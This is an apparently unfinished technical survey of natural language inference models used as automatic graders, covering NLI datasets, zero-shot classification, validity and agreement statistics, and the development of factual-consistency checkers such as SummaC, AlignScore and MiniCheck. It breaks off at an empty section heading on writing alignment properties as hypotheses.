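# Natural language inference models as automatic graders of alignment properties: how valid are their scores?

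## What a natural language inference model computes, and what makes a grade valid

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, is true, assuming another text, the premise, is true. The answer is one of three labels. Suppose the premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, so its label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so its label is neutral. These examples come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave the workers who wrote their dataset, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

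Researchers first used NLI to test how well computers handle meaning, and later began using NLI models to grade what other models write. A grader is any model whose output serves as a score or label for another model's output. If the premise is a news article and the hypothesis is a machine-written summary, the NLI model's probability of entailment can serve as a score for the summary's accuracy. If the premise is a chatbot's answer and the hypothesis is "This response agrees with the statement", the same probability can serve as a measure of the chatbot's opinions. An NLI model can be very good at its own task and still be a poor grader, because its developers did not train it to judge harm, bias or political opinion.

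Entailment in this sense is looser than in logic. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to rely on the caption and on what they knew about the world, so the label records what an ordinary reader would infer. Contradiction also depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event. For example, Bowman and colleagues note that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both refer to the same sinking. The dataset meets this condition by having premise and hypothesis describe one photograph. A grader relies on the same assumption, so its contradiction score means little when the two texts have different subjects.

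### From two texts to three probabilities

The usual design goes back to BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), an encoder. An encoder is a neural network that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's context. BERT joins the two texts into a single sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between them, and tags each token with the text it belongs to. In every layer, each token's vector draws on the vectors of all the others, so the premise and hypothesis interact from the first layer. A small final layer then turns the front marker's vector, which represents the whole pair, into three numbers called logits, one per label.

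Two descendants of this design, DeBERTa and BART, appear often in work on grading. DeBERTa keeps separate vectors for a word's content and its position. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argued that the link between two words depends on both. For example, "deep" and "learning" are much more closely related when they are next to each other. BART has an encoder and a decoder. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, trained it to restore text they had corrupted. For classification, the encoder and decoder both receive the joined pair, and the vector at the final token feeds the classifier. On MNLI, a standard NLI test, the large versions of both models reach 90 to 91% accuracy.

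The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Write $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$ for the logits of entailment, neutral and contradiction. The probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

With logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the probabilities are 0.786 for entailment, 0.175 for neutral and 0.039 for contradiction. The entailment score is either the entailment probability or a number computed from all three probabilities.

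The three probabilities sum to one whatever the input, so even unrelated or garbled texts produce numbers that look confident. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing. Training rewards the model for assigning probability to the label that annotators chose. An entailment score of 0.786 for "This response is harmful" therefore estimates how likely annotators are to choose the entailment label. It doesn't mean that the response is 79% harmful, or that it is more harmful than one that scores 0.6.

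### What the models learned from

Three datasets supply much of the training data. One is SNLI, the Stanford corpus of Bowman and colleagues, which has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses, one per label for each caption, without seeing the photo. The sentences are short, averaging 14.1 tokens for premises and 8.3 for hypotheses. Captions describe concrete scenes, so they seldom involve belief, obligation or time.

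*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs meant to fix that narrowness. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report on the September 11 attacks. A group of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses, again one per label. Premises average 22.3 words, and the longest has 401. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can test a model on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

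*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ANLI dataset. Workers were given a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that the current model would label incorrectly. Other people then checked the worker's label. The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model after each. In one example, the passage mentioned a journalist's assassination and the hypothesis was that someone "laid waste to" him; the model failed to recognize the idiom and answered neutral. First-round passages came from Wikipedia and were 250–600 characters long. The third round added news, fiction, how-to articles, and court and debate transcripts. After training on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored about 91% on MNLI but 31% on ANLI, where guessing gets 33%. Some of that gap is by design, because the ANLI test set includes only pairs that fooled a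 model.

None of the three datasets contains a chatbot's response. Nearly all ANLI passages are longer than twenty words, compared with fewer than 40% of MNLI premises, but in every dataset 5% or fewer of the hypotheses are that long. The labels also have more flaws than the accuracy figures suggest. The workers' writing habits left patterns that let a model predict some answers without the premise, and people disagree about many pairs. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI pairs for which a large language model's answer differed from the label, and found some ambiguity in every one.

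### Classifying without training examples

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) introduced a method that lets a model trained on photo captions sort texts by topic, emotion or opinion. The text is the premise, and each label fills in a template to form a hypothesis. The template for topics such as "sports" or "politics" was "this text is about ?", and the one for emotions was "this text expresses ?". The NLI model scores each hypothesis, and the text gets the label with the highest entailment score. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was trained on no examples with those labels, so a user can add a category by writing one more hypothesis.

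The method spread widely, helped by a ready-made tool in the Hugging Face software library. By December 2023, users had downloaded the older zero-shot classifiers of Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues more than 55 million times. *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody wrote the NLI datasets with such templates in mind. The workers wrote statements about dogs and housing budgets, and had no instructions to write sentences about a text's topic or toxicity. Laurer and colleagues added 28 ordinary classification datasets to the training data, rewritten as premise–hypothesis pairs, with at most 500 texts per class. Performance on tasks held out of training rose by 9.4% on average. Much of an NLI model's ability to judge a sentence about a text therefore has to come from examples of that kind.

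Unlike classification, grading also requires a score to mean the same thing for every response. A topic classifier only has to rank "sports" above "politics" for one text, but a harmfulness grader often scores thousands of responses against a single hypothesis.

### Alignment properties

An alignment property is a feature of a model's output that is relevant to whether the model behaves as intended. Five such properties recur in work with NLI graders, and NLI grading suits some of them much better than others.

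Of the alignment properties, groundedness fits NLI best. A response is grounded, or factually consistent, if its source supports it. *TRUE* (2022) compares consistency metrics on eleven datasets. Its strict definition requires all the factual information in the text to be consistent with the source, whether or not it is true in the world. Opinions and small talk are exempt. With the source as the premise and the response as the hypothesis, grading groundedness is nearly the same task the NLI model was trained on. *TRUE* reduces the labels to two, and a claim that the source neither supports nor refutes counts as inconsistent.

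For the other four properties, the response is usually the premise and the hypothesis is a sentence about it. Refusal, meaning that the response declines the request, is usually explicit in the wording, though some responses apologise and then comply. Expressed values are the positions a response takes, such as that taxes should rise, and the grader has to distinguish endorsing a position from reporting it. Harmfulness depends on what would happen if someone acted on the response. Directions for mixing two cleaning products may never mention toxic gas, and a grader that doesn't know the chemistry would find nothing in the text that entails harm. Social bias may appear only when several responses are compared. If a model suggests nursing to women and surgery to men, for example, each suggestion looks harmless on its own.

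People also disagree about what some of these words mean. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers named harmlessness as a typical case among alignment benchmarks. If researchers haven't agreed on what harmless means, a sentence containing the word "harmful" doesn't specify what a grader should measure.

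### A repeatable score can still be wrong

An NLI model gives the same response and hypothesis the same scores each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, because its weights are fixed and the calculation involves no chance. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls this test–retest reliability, which means that measurements taken at different times stay the same as long as the thing measured hasn't changed. Reliability in the broader sense also requires similar inputs to get similar scores, and an NLI model can fail that if a small rewording of the hypothesis changes the score.

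Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. If a harmfulness grader's score actually depended on violent vocabulary, an answer explaining how to kill a frozen computer process would get a high score every time. The score would be perfectly repeatable but wrong, and averaging over more runs would not correct it because each run would make the same error.

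*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use language models as judges, borrows a four-level scheme from measurement theory that helps to locate such errors. The first level is the broad concept with all its possible meanings, in this case harm. The second is one specific definition, such as "gives practical help with injuring someone". The third is the indicator, the instrument that scores each case, which for an NLI grader is the model together with its hypothesis sentence. The fourth is the scores. A measurement is valid when the scores can be interpreted in terms of the chosen definition. The frozen-process error arises between the definition and the indicator, so a better model or hypothesis sentence might fix it. If the evaluator meant to include fraud but the definition left it out, changing the model will not help.

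Validity comes in degrees and depends on context. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for it, including whether the measure covers all the relevant parts of the property and whether its scores agree with what people already know. For example, if developers remove a model's safety training, a harmfulness grader should give the model's responses higher scores than before.

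A more direct test is to edit the text and check whether the score changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the property unchanged, and to change its verdict when a minimal edit changes the property. Most consistency checks cover only the first requirement. The paper tested seven judges on both kinds of edit in four domains, with human annotators deciding the direction in which the property had changed. Judges that scored 0.945 for stability scored only 0.319 for responsiveness. They tended to notice when a claim had become broader but miss when it had become more strongly committed. These judges were not NLI models, but the test applies directly to NLI models too, and a deterministic grader deserves even less credit for being stable.

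Invalid scores do the most damage when the errors favour one side of a comparison. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating language models whose evaluators wanted to count false assertions. The judge flagged any statement that was incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake appeared to have made it. Because these reports were tied to the design being tested, the errors biased the comparison instead of adding noise. Three other capable judges reproduced the problem when scored in the same way. An NLI model scored on contradiction alone has the same problem, since it also detects incompatible content without identifying who is asserting it.

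### Measuring agreement

To check a grader, evaluators compare its labels with gold labels, usually from people. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example from Meta with 1,000 items, of which 83 are real violations. Read "violation" as "harmful response", and the results for their Judge A look like this:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
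| Graded harmful | 63 | 133 | 196 |
| Graded harmless | 20 | 784 | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of correct labels, here (63 + 784) / 1,000, or 0.85. A grader that labeled every response harmless would have a higher accuracy, 0.92, because 917 of the responses are harmless, but it would never catch a harmful one. When harm is rare, accuracy depends mostly on how a grader labels the harmless responses.

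Balanced accuracy is the share of correct labels within each class, averaged over the two classes. Judge A correctly labels 63 of 83 harmful responses (0.76) and 784 of 917 harmless ones (0.85), so its balanced accuracy is 0.81. The lazy grader scores 1.0 on one class and 0 on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

Macro F1 also treats the classes equally, but it depends on precision, the share of a grader's "harmful" labels that are correct. For Judge A, that is 63 of 196, or 0.32. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and its recall, the share of the class that the grader labels correctly. Judge A's F1 is 0.45 for harmful and 0.91 for harmless, and its macro F1 is their average, 0.68.

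Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Judge A labels 19.6% of the items "harmful", and 8.3% of the gold labels are "harmful". Two raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.196 × 0.083 + 0.804 × 0.917 = 0.754 of the items. Kappa is therefore (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.38.

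Collot and colleagues compare Judge A with a more cautious Judge B, which catches 47 of the harmful responses and raises 69 false alarms. Kappa for both follows from the counts:

| Grader | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Judge B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Always "harmless" | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The statistics disagree about which judge is better. Collot and colleagues side with balanced accuracy, and their reason has to do with what evaluators usually want, which is to compare models. Let $x$ be the true rate of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

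$$y = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot x + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is called Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A true difference of four percentage points would appear as about 2.5 points with Judge A and about two with Judge B. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 68% for accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so it included judges far worse than anyone would use, and the advantage of balanced accuracy could differ in practice.

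Judge A is the worse choice for estimating the rate of harmful responses itself, unless the user corrects for its errors. The true rate is 8.3%, but Judge A's estimate is 19.6% and Judge B's is 11.6%. The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models. If one model's style triggers more false alarms, the models' scores can differ even when their true rates are the same.

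Another drawback of kappa and macro F1 is that they depend on the share of harmful responses in the test set. If half the responses were harmful and Judge A's two error rates stayed the same, its kappa would rise from 0.38 to 0.61. Kappas from test sets with different shares of harmful responses are therefore not directly comparable.

Unlike these numbers, ROC AUC does not require a cutoff that turns scores into labels. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful responses caught against the share of harmless ones flagged, at every possible cutoff. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *TRUE* uses it to compare metrics without fixing a cutoff for each. But a good ranking does not guarantee good labels. If every harmful response scored 0.04 and every harmless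 one 0.02, ROC AUC would be 1, but a cutoff of 0.5 would catch none of the harmful responses.

*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared the macro F1 of 38 models on 22 zero-shot classification datasets. The widely used BART model trained on MNLI averaged 0.51, and the best NLI model, a DeBERTa, averaged 0.60. A much larger model built to rank search results scored highest overall, at 0.72, and general language models of up to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, reached 0.67. For a grader, the variation in one model's scores across tasks is more informative. The same DeBERTa scored 0.90 on sentiment, 0.50 on a group of topic datasets that includes insults, threats and toxic comments, and 0.42 on emotion. The number of labels ranges from two to dozens across these tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, a high score on sentiment is weak evidence that the model can recognise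 threats.

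## How entailment scoring was developed to check summaries

Researchers first used NLI models as graders on machine-written news summaries, where the source article should entail everything in the summary. Newer systems outperform the graders of 2019 to 2024, but many of the ideas behind current graders date from those years.

### Why word overlap missed factual errors

The standard measure of a summary at the time was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A summary can share many words with the reference and still get the facts wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example based on a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary named him Nigel, put him in a different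 party and reported that he was already mayor. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, well above the system's average of 30.0 over 500 articles.

ROUGE can also mislead people who compare systems. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, paid crowdworkers to check 100 summaries from each of three systems against the source articles. The oldest system had the lowest ROUGE-1 score, 39.5, but only 8% of its summaries contained an error. Two newer systems scored higher, at 40.9 and 41.5, but 26% and 25% of their summaries contained errors. The newer systems reworded the articles more, which probably gave them more chances to make mistakes. One article said that Prince George would soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth, but the summary said that Prince George was due to give birth. Every word in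 the false sentence came from the article, so counting the words it shared with the source would not have exposed the error either.

### The first entailment graders

Falke and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by having an NLI model score several candidate summaries of the same article and keeping the one with the highest score. To compute the score, they paired each summary sentence with every article sentence, took the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averaged these probabilities.

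Researchers tested five NLI models on 107 articles that each had at least one correct and one incorrect candidate summary. The summarizer's first choice was wrong for 42% of the articles. Reranking the candidates with BERT reduced that to 28%, but two older models achieved only small improvements and the other two made the results worse. The researchers then tried one of the older models, ESIM, on 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because reranking replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. The increase could be due to chance, but the test showed no improvement. The researchers did not have access to BERT in time for this second test.

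In a simpler experiment, each of 373 test items had an article sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one. ESIM scored the incorrect sentence higher in 32% of cases and BERT in 36%, while people chose it in 16%. In one item, the article said a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary said the house "was built for inspection" a day after his death, and all five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suggest the models made such errors because they had been trained on captions and other text unlike news, and because they relied on shared words as a shortcut.

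Maynez and colleagues found more reason for optimism. They asked three annotators to mark unsupported words in single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems had each summarized every article, and the annotators also judged the BBC's own opening sentence. Each error, or hallucination, was classed as intrinsic if it misrepresented something in the article, such as by calling a candidate the former mayor, or extrinsic if it added something the article didn't contain, such as the name Nigel. For every system, more than 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination that all three annotators had marked. So did 77% of the BBC's sentences, because journalists often open with background that the rest of the article leaves out.

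The researchers then compared several automatic scores with the annotators' judgments, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the summaries identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The entailment probability from a BERT model trained on MNLI had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness to the source, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.04 for a metric based on answering questions. Although a correlation of 0.43 is moderate, the entailment score was useful for selecting summaries. Choosing the most strongly entailed of the four systems' summaries for each article raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system.

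### Training on artificial errors

Ordinary NLI data didn't resemble summaries, so one remedy was to make training data that did. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) took single sentences from news articles and changed them by rule. They translated sentences into another language and back, and labelled the resulting paraphrases consistent. To make inconsistent sentences, they swapped a name, number or pronoun for another one, or added or removed "not". They also duplicated or deleted a few random words to imitate the errors real summarizers make. This produced about a million examples without any human labelling. The model trained on them, FactCC, reads the whole article together with one summary sentence.

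Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences from real summarizers, which they labelled themselves, and it had a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same BERT model trained on MNLI scored 51.5%, barely better than guessing. However, they had removed the neutral examples from MNLI before training, so the comparison probably understates how well a model trained on the full dataset could do.

FactCC's advantage was also narrow. In later tests on other collections of summaries, its balanced accuracy fell to between 57% and 63%. The model had learned to detect the kinds of errors that its training-data rules produced. Kryściński and colleagues had already noticed that most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to create by rule.

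### How SummaC computes a score

In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) returned to NLI models and argued that earlier attempts had often given them texts of the wrong length. Each text in an MNLI pair is usually a single sentence, while a news article may have fifty. In one of their examples, an NLI model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary produced an entailment probability of 0.91, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's third sentence. When the model compared the texts sentence by sentence, that sentence scored no higher than 0.04 against any sentence in the document.

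SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair, with the source sentence as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis. Suppose the source has three sentences and the summary has two, with these entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
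| Source sentence 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Highest** | **0.92** | **0.30** |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), keeps the highest value in each column and averages those values. Here the score is (0.92 + 0.30) / 2, or 0.61. In general, if $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $n$ sentences, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} E_{ij}$$

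Falke and colleagues had used the same rule. Taking the maximum over source sentences makes sense because one supporting sentence is enough, even if the rest of the article is about something else. But it fails when support is spread over several sentences. If one source sentence says that Rao joined the board in May and another says that she resigned in June, neither alone entails "Rao left the board within two months". Averaging over summary sentences can also hide a single false one. A summary with nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still scores 0.86.

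The second version, SummaC-Conv, is meant to be less sensitive to a single extreme value, since one mistaken 0.98 is enough to make SummaC-ZS accept a false sentence. It uses all the values in a column, counting how many fall into each of several equal ranges. With five ranges (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on), the first summary sentence in the table has the counts 2, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the second has 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. In practice SummaC-Conv uses 50 ranges. A small learned layer multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to give one number per summary sentence, and SummaC-Conv averages those numbers. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

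### What made SummaC work

To test both versions, Laban and colleagues combined six datasets of news summaries with human labels. The share of consistent summaries ranged from 7% to 91% across the datasets, so they measured balanced accuracy. SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%. The best earlier method, a question-answering metric called QuestEval, averaged 69.4%, and an NLI model applied to whole documents and summaries averaged 61.3%. SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

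These figures are generous because the researchers used labelled examples to choose each dataset's cutoff between consistent and inconsistent. Someone grading a new kind of text usually has no such examples.

Splitting the text explained only part of the improvement. With a model trained on MNLI alone, SummaC-ZS scored 56% when it compared whole texts and 70% when it compared sentences. The final system's NLI model was also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from corrections to Wikipedia, in which many claims agree with one version of a sentence and conflict with the other. With that model, SummaC-ZS scored 72.1% either way. Better training data apparently taught the model to handle longer texts, or at least to notice the small factual changes that matter in summaries.

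The choice of NLI model also explains much of Falke and colleagues' disappointing result. When Laban and colleagues used one of the same older models in SummaC-ZS, it scored only 57%, although the rule for combining scores was the same.

### TRUE and the question-answering metrics

*TRUE* widened the comparison from news summaries to other kinds of text that should follow a source. It used eleven datasets: five of summaries, three of chatbot dialogue, two of fact verification and one of paraphrases. It measured how accurately a metric scored individual texts, whereas earlier studies had often measured whether a metric ranked whole systems in the right order.

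The main alternatives to NLI were question-answering metrics, which generate questions from the text under test, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. If a summary says that an activist died at 87 and the source says 92, a question about her age produces two different answers. The strongest such metric, Q², uses an NLI model for the comparison, so it also depends partly on entailment.

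The NLI entry in *TRUE* was T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model, trained on ANLI. It took the whole source as the premise and the whole generated text as the hypothesis. The table shows ROC AUC multiplied by 100, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing. The average leaves out the two fact-verification datasets because the training data for SummaC's NLI model included some of their examples.

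| Metric | Average of nine datasets | One-sentence news summaries (QAGS-XSum) | Dialogue (DialFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B NLI model | 81.5 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| SummaC-ZS | 81.4 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 70.9 | 86.1 |
| Word overlap with the source | 63.8 | 51.1 | 72.3 |
| Mean of the top three metrics | 86.0 | 84.8 | 90.4 |

The three leading metrics were almost equal on average but differed a lot on particular datasets. Q² was worse than the T5 model on one-sentence summaries and better on two of the three dialogue datasets. The dialogue results are the closest match to grading chatbots. Because the metrics made different mistakes, averaging their scores worked better than using any one of them. A smaller T5 model with the same training scored lower, averaging 76.8. All three metrics did worse on sources longer than about 200 tokens.

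On the dialogue dataset BEGIN, word overlap scored 86.4, higher than the T5 model's 82.6. The inconsistent responses in BEGIN shared far fewer words with their sources than the consistent ones did, so a metric could score well by counting shared words, regardless of meaning. In a test on BEGIN alone, word overlap would have looked like a valid measure of groundedness.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. Researchers re-examined 80 examples where all three leading metrics disagreed with the label, and found that the label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 examples, only 10 had wrong labels. Once metrics reach a certain level of accuracy, then, a benchmark can count their correct grades as errors.

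### AlignScore and MiniCheck: better training data

AlignScore, from 2023, kept the basic design and broadened the training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that this data covered seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. The training set had 4.7 million examples, each rewritten as a pair of texts with a label for how well the second matched the first. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, which gives the model more context than SummaC uses. It then takes the highest chunk score for each sentence of the claim and averages those scores.

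*MiniCheck* (2024) took the opposite approach, using about 14,000 artificial examples focused on older checkers' tendency to miss a single unsupported fact in an otherwise correct sentence. A chatbot's sentence often contains several facts, and the evidence for each may be spread over several sentences of the source.

One of MiniCheck's two procedures starts with a human-written claim. A language model divides the claim into separate facts. GPT-4 then writes two sentences for each fact, such that the fact follows only from both together. For "Marta is older than Piotr", the two sentences might give their years of birth. GPT-4 next writes a document that includes all the sentences and so supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence, such as Piotr's year of birth, gives a nearly identical document that no longer supports it. A model can't tell the two documents apart by topic or vocabulary,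 so it has to check every fact.

The other procedure starts with a real document, so that the model doesn't train only on artificial ones. GPT-4 summarizes part of the document in one sentence. The procedure then deletes the document's sentences one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The developers of MiniCheck also built a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, from ten existing datasets. It covers news summaries, summaries of meetings and interviews, answers from search engines and chatbots, and claims on Wikipedia. Most of the claims came from recent language models, and people labelled each one as supported or unsupported. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. Unlike SummaC's benchmark, it applies one fixed cutoff everywhere, normally 0.5. These were the results in 2024:

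| Checker | Parameters | Training data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B trained on several NLI datasets | 11 billion | 1.7 million pairs | 61.0 |
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | 770 million | 163,000 pairs | 61.4 |
| SummaC-Conv | 60 million | NLI data and FactCC examples | 62.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 60 million | NLI data | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million pairs | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 35,000 pairs | 74.7 |
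| GPT-4 | not published | general | 75.3 |

The two Flan-T5 models differ only in their training. MiniCheck was trained on its artificial examples plus 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, and it scored 13 points higher than the model trained on all of ANLI. A standard NLI dataset evidently doesn't teach a model everything it needs to check a chatbot's claims. MiniCheck also nearly matched GPT-4, and grading the 13,000 test claims cost about $0.24 with MiniCheck, compared with $107 with GPT-4.

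SummaC-Conv, which uses learned weights, did better on news summaries than the SummaC version that uses a simple maximum and average, but it did worse on this broader mix. Training the aggregation step on one kind of text had made the grader less general.

### Where these checkers stand in 2025 and 2026

Claims still need to be checked against a source because new language models add unsupported ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara in which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing documents they were given.

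The LLM-AggreFact benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and a public leaderboard. The benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduced Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, trained on synthetic data generated by a Llama model. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a score of 77.4 for it in comparisons from October 2025, close to the scores of two much more general models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2) and Qwen3-32B (77.6).

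By November 2026, the top five places belonged to "decision models", which take any question with a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each one. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, which combines the answers of three models, averaged 79.51. Their company sells the system, but they fixed its design before the test and released its prediction for every claim. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so its 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max is well within the margin of error. On a sample of the claims, a general frontier model did about as well as the full system.

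The next table compares five checkers on four of the datasets. The average leaves out RAGTruth so that every row covers the same ten datasets.

| Checker | News summaries (CNN) | One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 55.2 | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 71.4 | 66.0 | 58.3 | 70.4 |
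| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 72.2 | 59.0 | 74.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 65.5 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 76.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 67.6 | 78.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 | 78.4 |

Metrics have improved a lot on Wikipedia claims but barely on ExpertQA. Two of the older metrics are near chance on the CNN summaries, which come from stronger summarizers than most of those in SummaC's benchmark. The small MiniCheck model from 2024 still scores two points higher on these summaries than the 2026 leader, but the gap could be luck because the dataset has only 57 unsupported claims.

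Bad labels may be lowering scores on ExpertQA. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the benchmark with ambiguous and mislabelled items removed, plus one further dataset. On the cleaned ExpertQA, GPT-4.1 scored 80.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74.4, whereas the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 60.9 on the original. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the size of the increase suggests that bad labels explain much of the apparent limit on scores. Si and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter checker that produces explanations for its verdicts. Its average was higher than those of GPT-5.2 and o3, so small specialized checkers were still competitive with much larger general models at the end of 2025.

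Balanced accuracy can hide how many errors a checker misses. One of the decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, had a balanced accuracy of 67 on the CNN summaries. It accepted 97% of the supported summaries but caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. GauntletScore caught 33, mostly because it checked each sentence separately.

### Supported is not the same as true

All these graders estimate whether a source supports a claim, and their scores are less valid for any other property, even a closely related one such as truth. Maynez and colleagues ran a second study in which annotators could use Wikipedia and Google to decide whether the unsupported summaries were true. The entailment score had a correlation of 0.26 with truth and 0.43 with faithfulness. One summary mentioned the "2016" London mayoral election. The year was correct but did not appear in the article, so a grader that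 compares the summary only with the article should mark it as unsupported.

A summary can be entailed by its article and still be poor. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always entails its own first sentence, so a system could score highly by copying that sentence every time. They recommend using entailment together with a measure such as ROUGE, which can detect when a summary omits the main content.

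Personal remarks in dialogue can also cause grading errors. *TRUE* exempts these remarks from its consistency requirement, but an NLI model's input doesn't include that rule. In one example from the paper, a chatbot said it had never heard of stamps and then correctly explained the word "philately" from its source. Two of the NLI metrics marked the response as inconsistent, probably because the source contained nothing about what the chatbot had heard of. Of 62 dialogue responses in the error analysis, 10 were misjudged because of such remarks.

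Entailment has therefore worked well for grading whether a source supports a claim, especially when the grader's training included realistic unsupported claims. A high score on LLM-AggreFact doesn't show that a model can grade harmfulness, refusal or political opinion, because these can't be judged by checking a source document.

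## Writing an alignment property as a hypothesis

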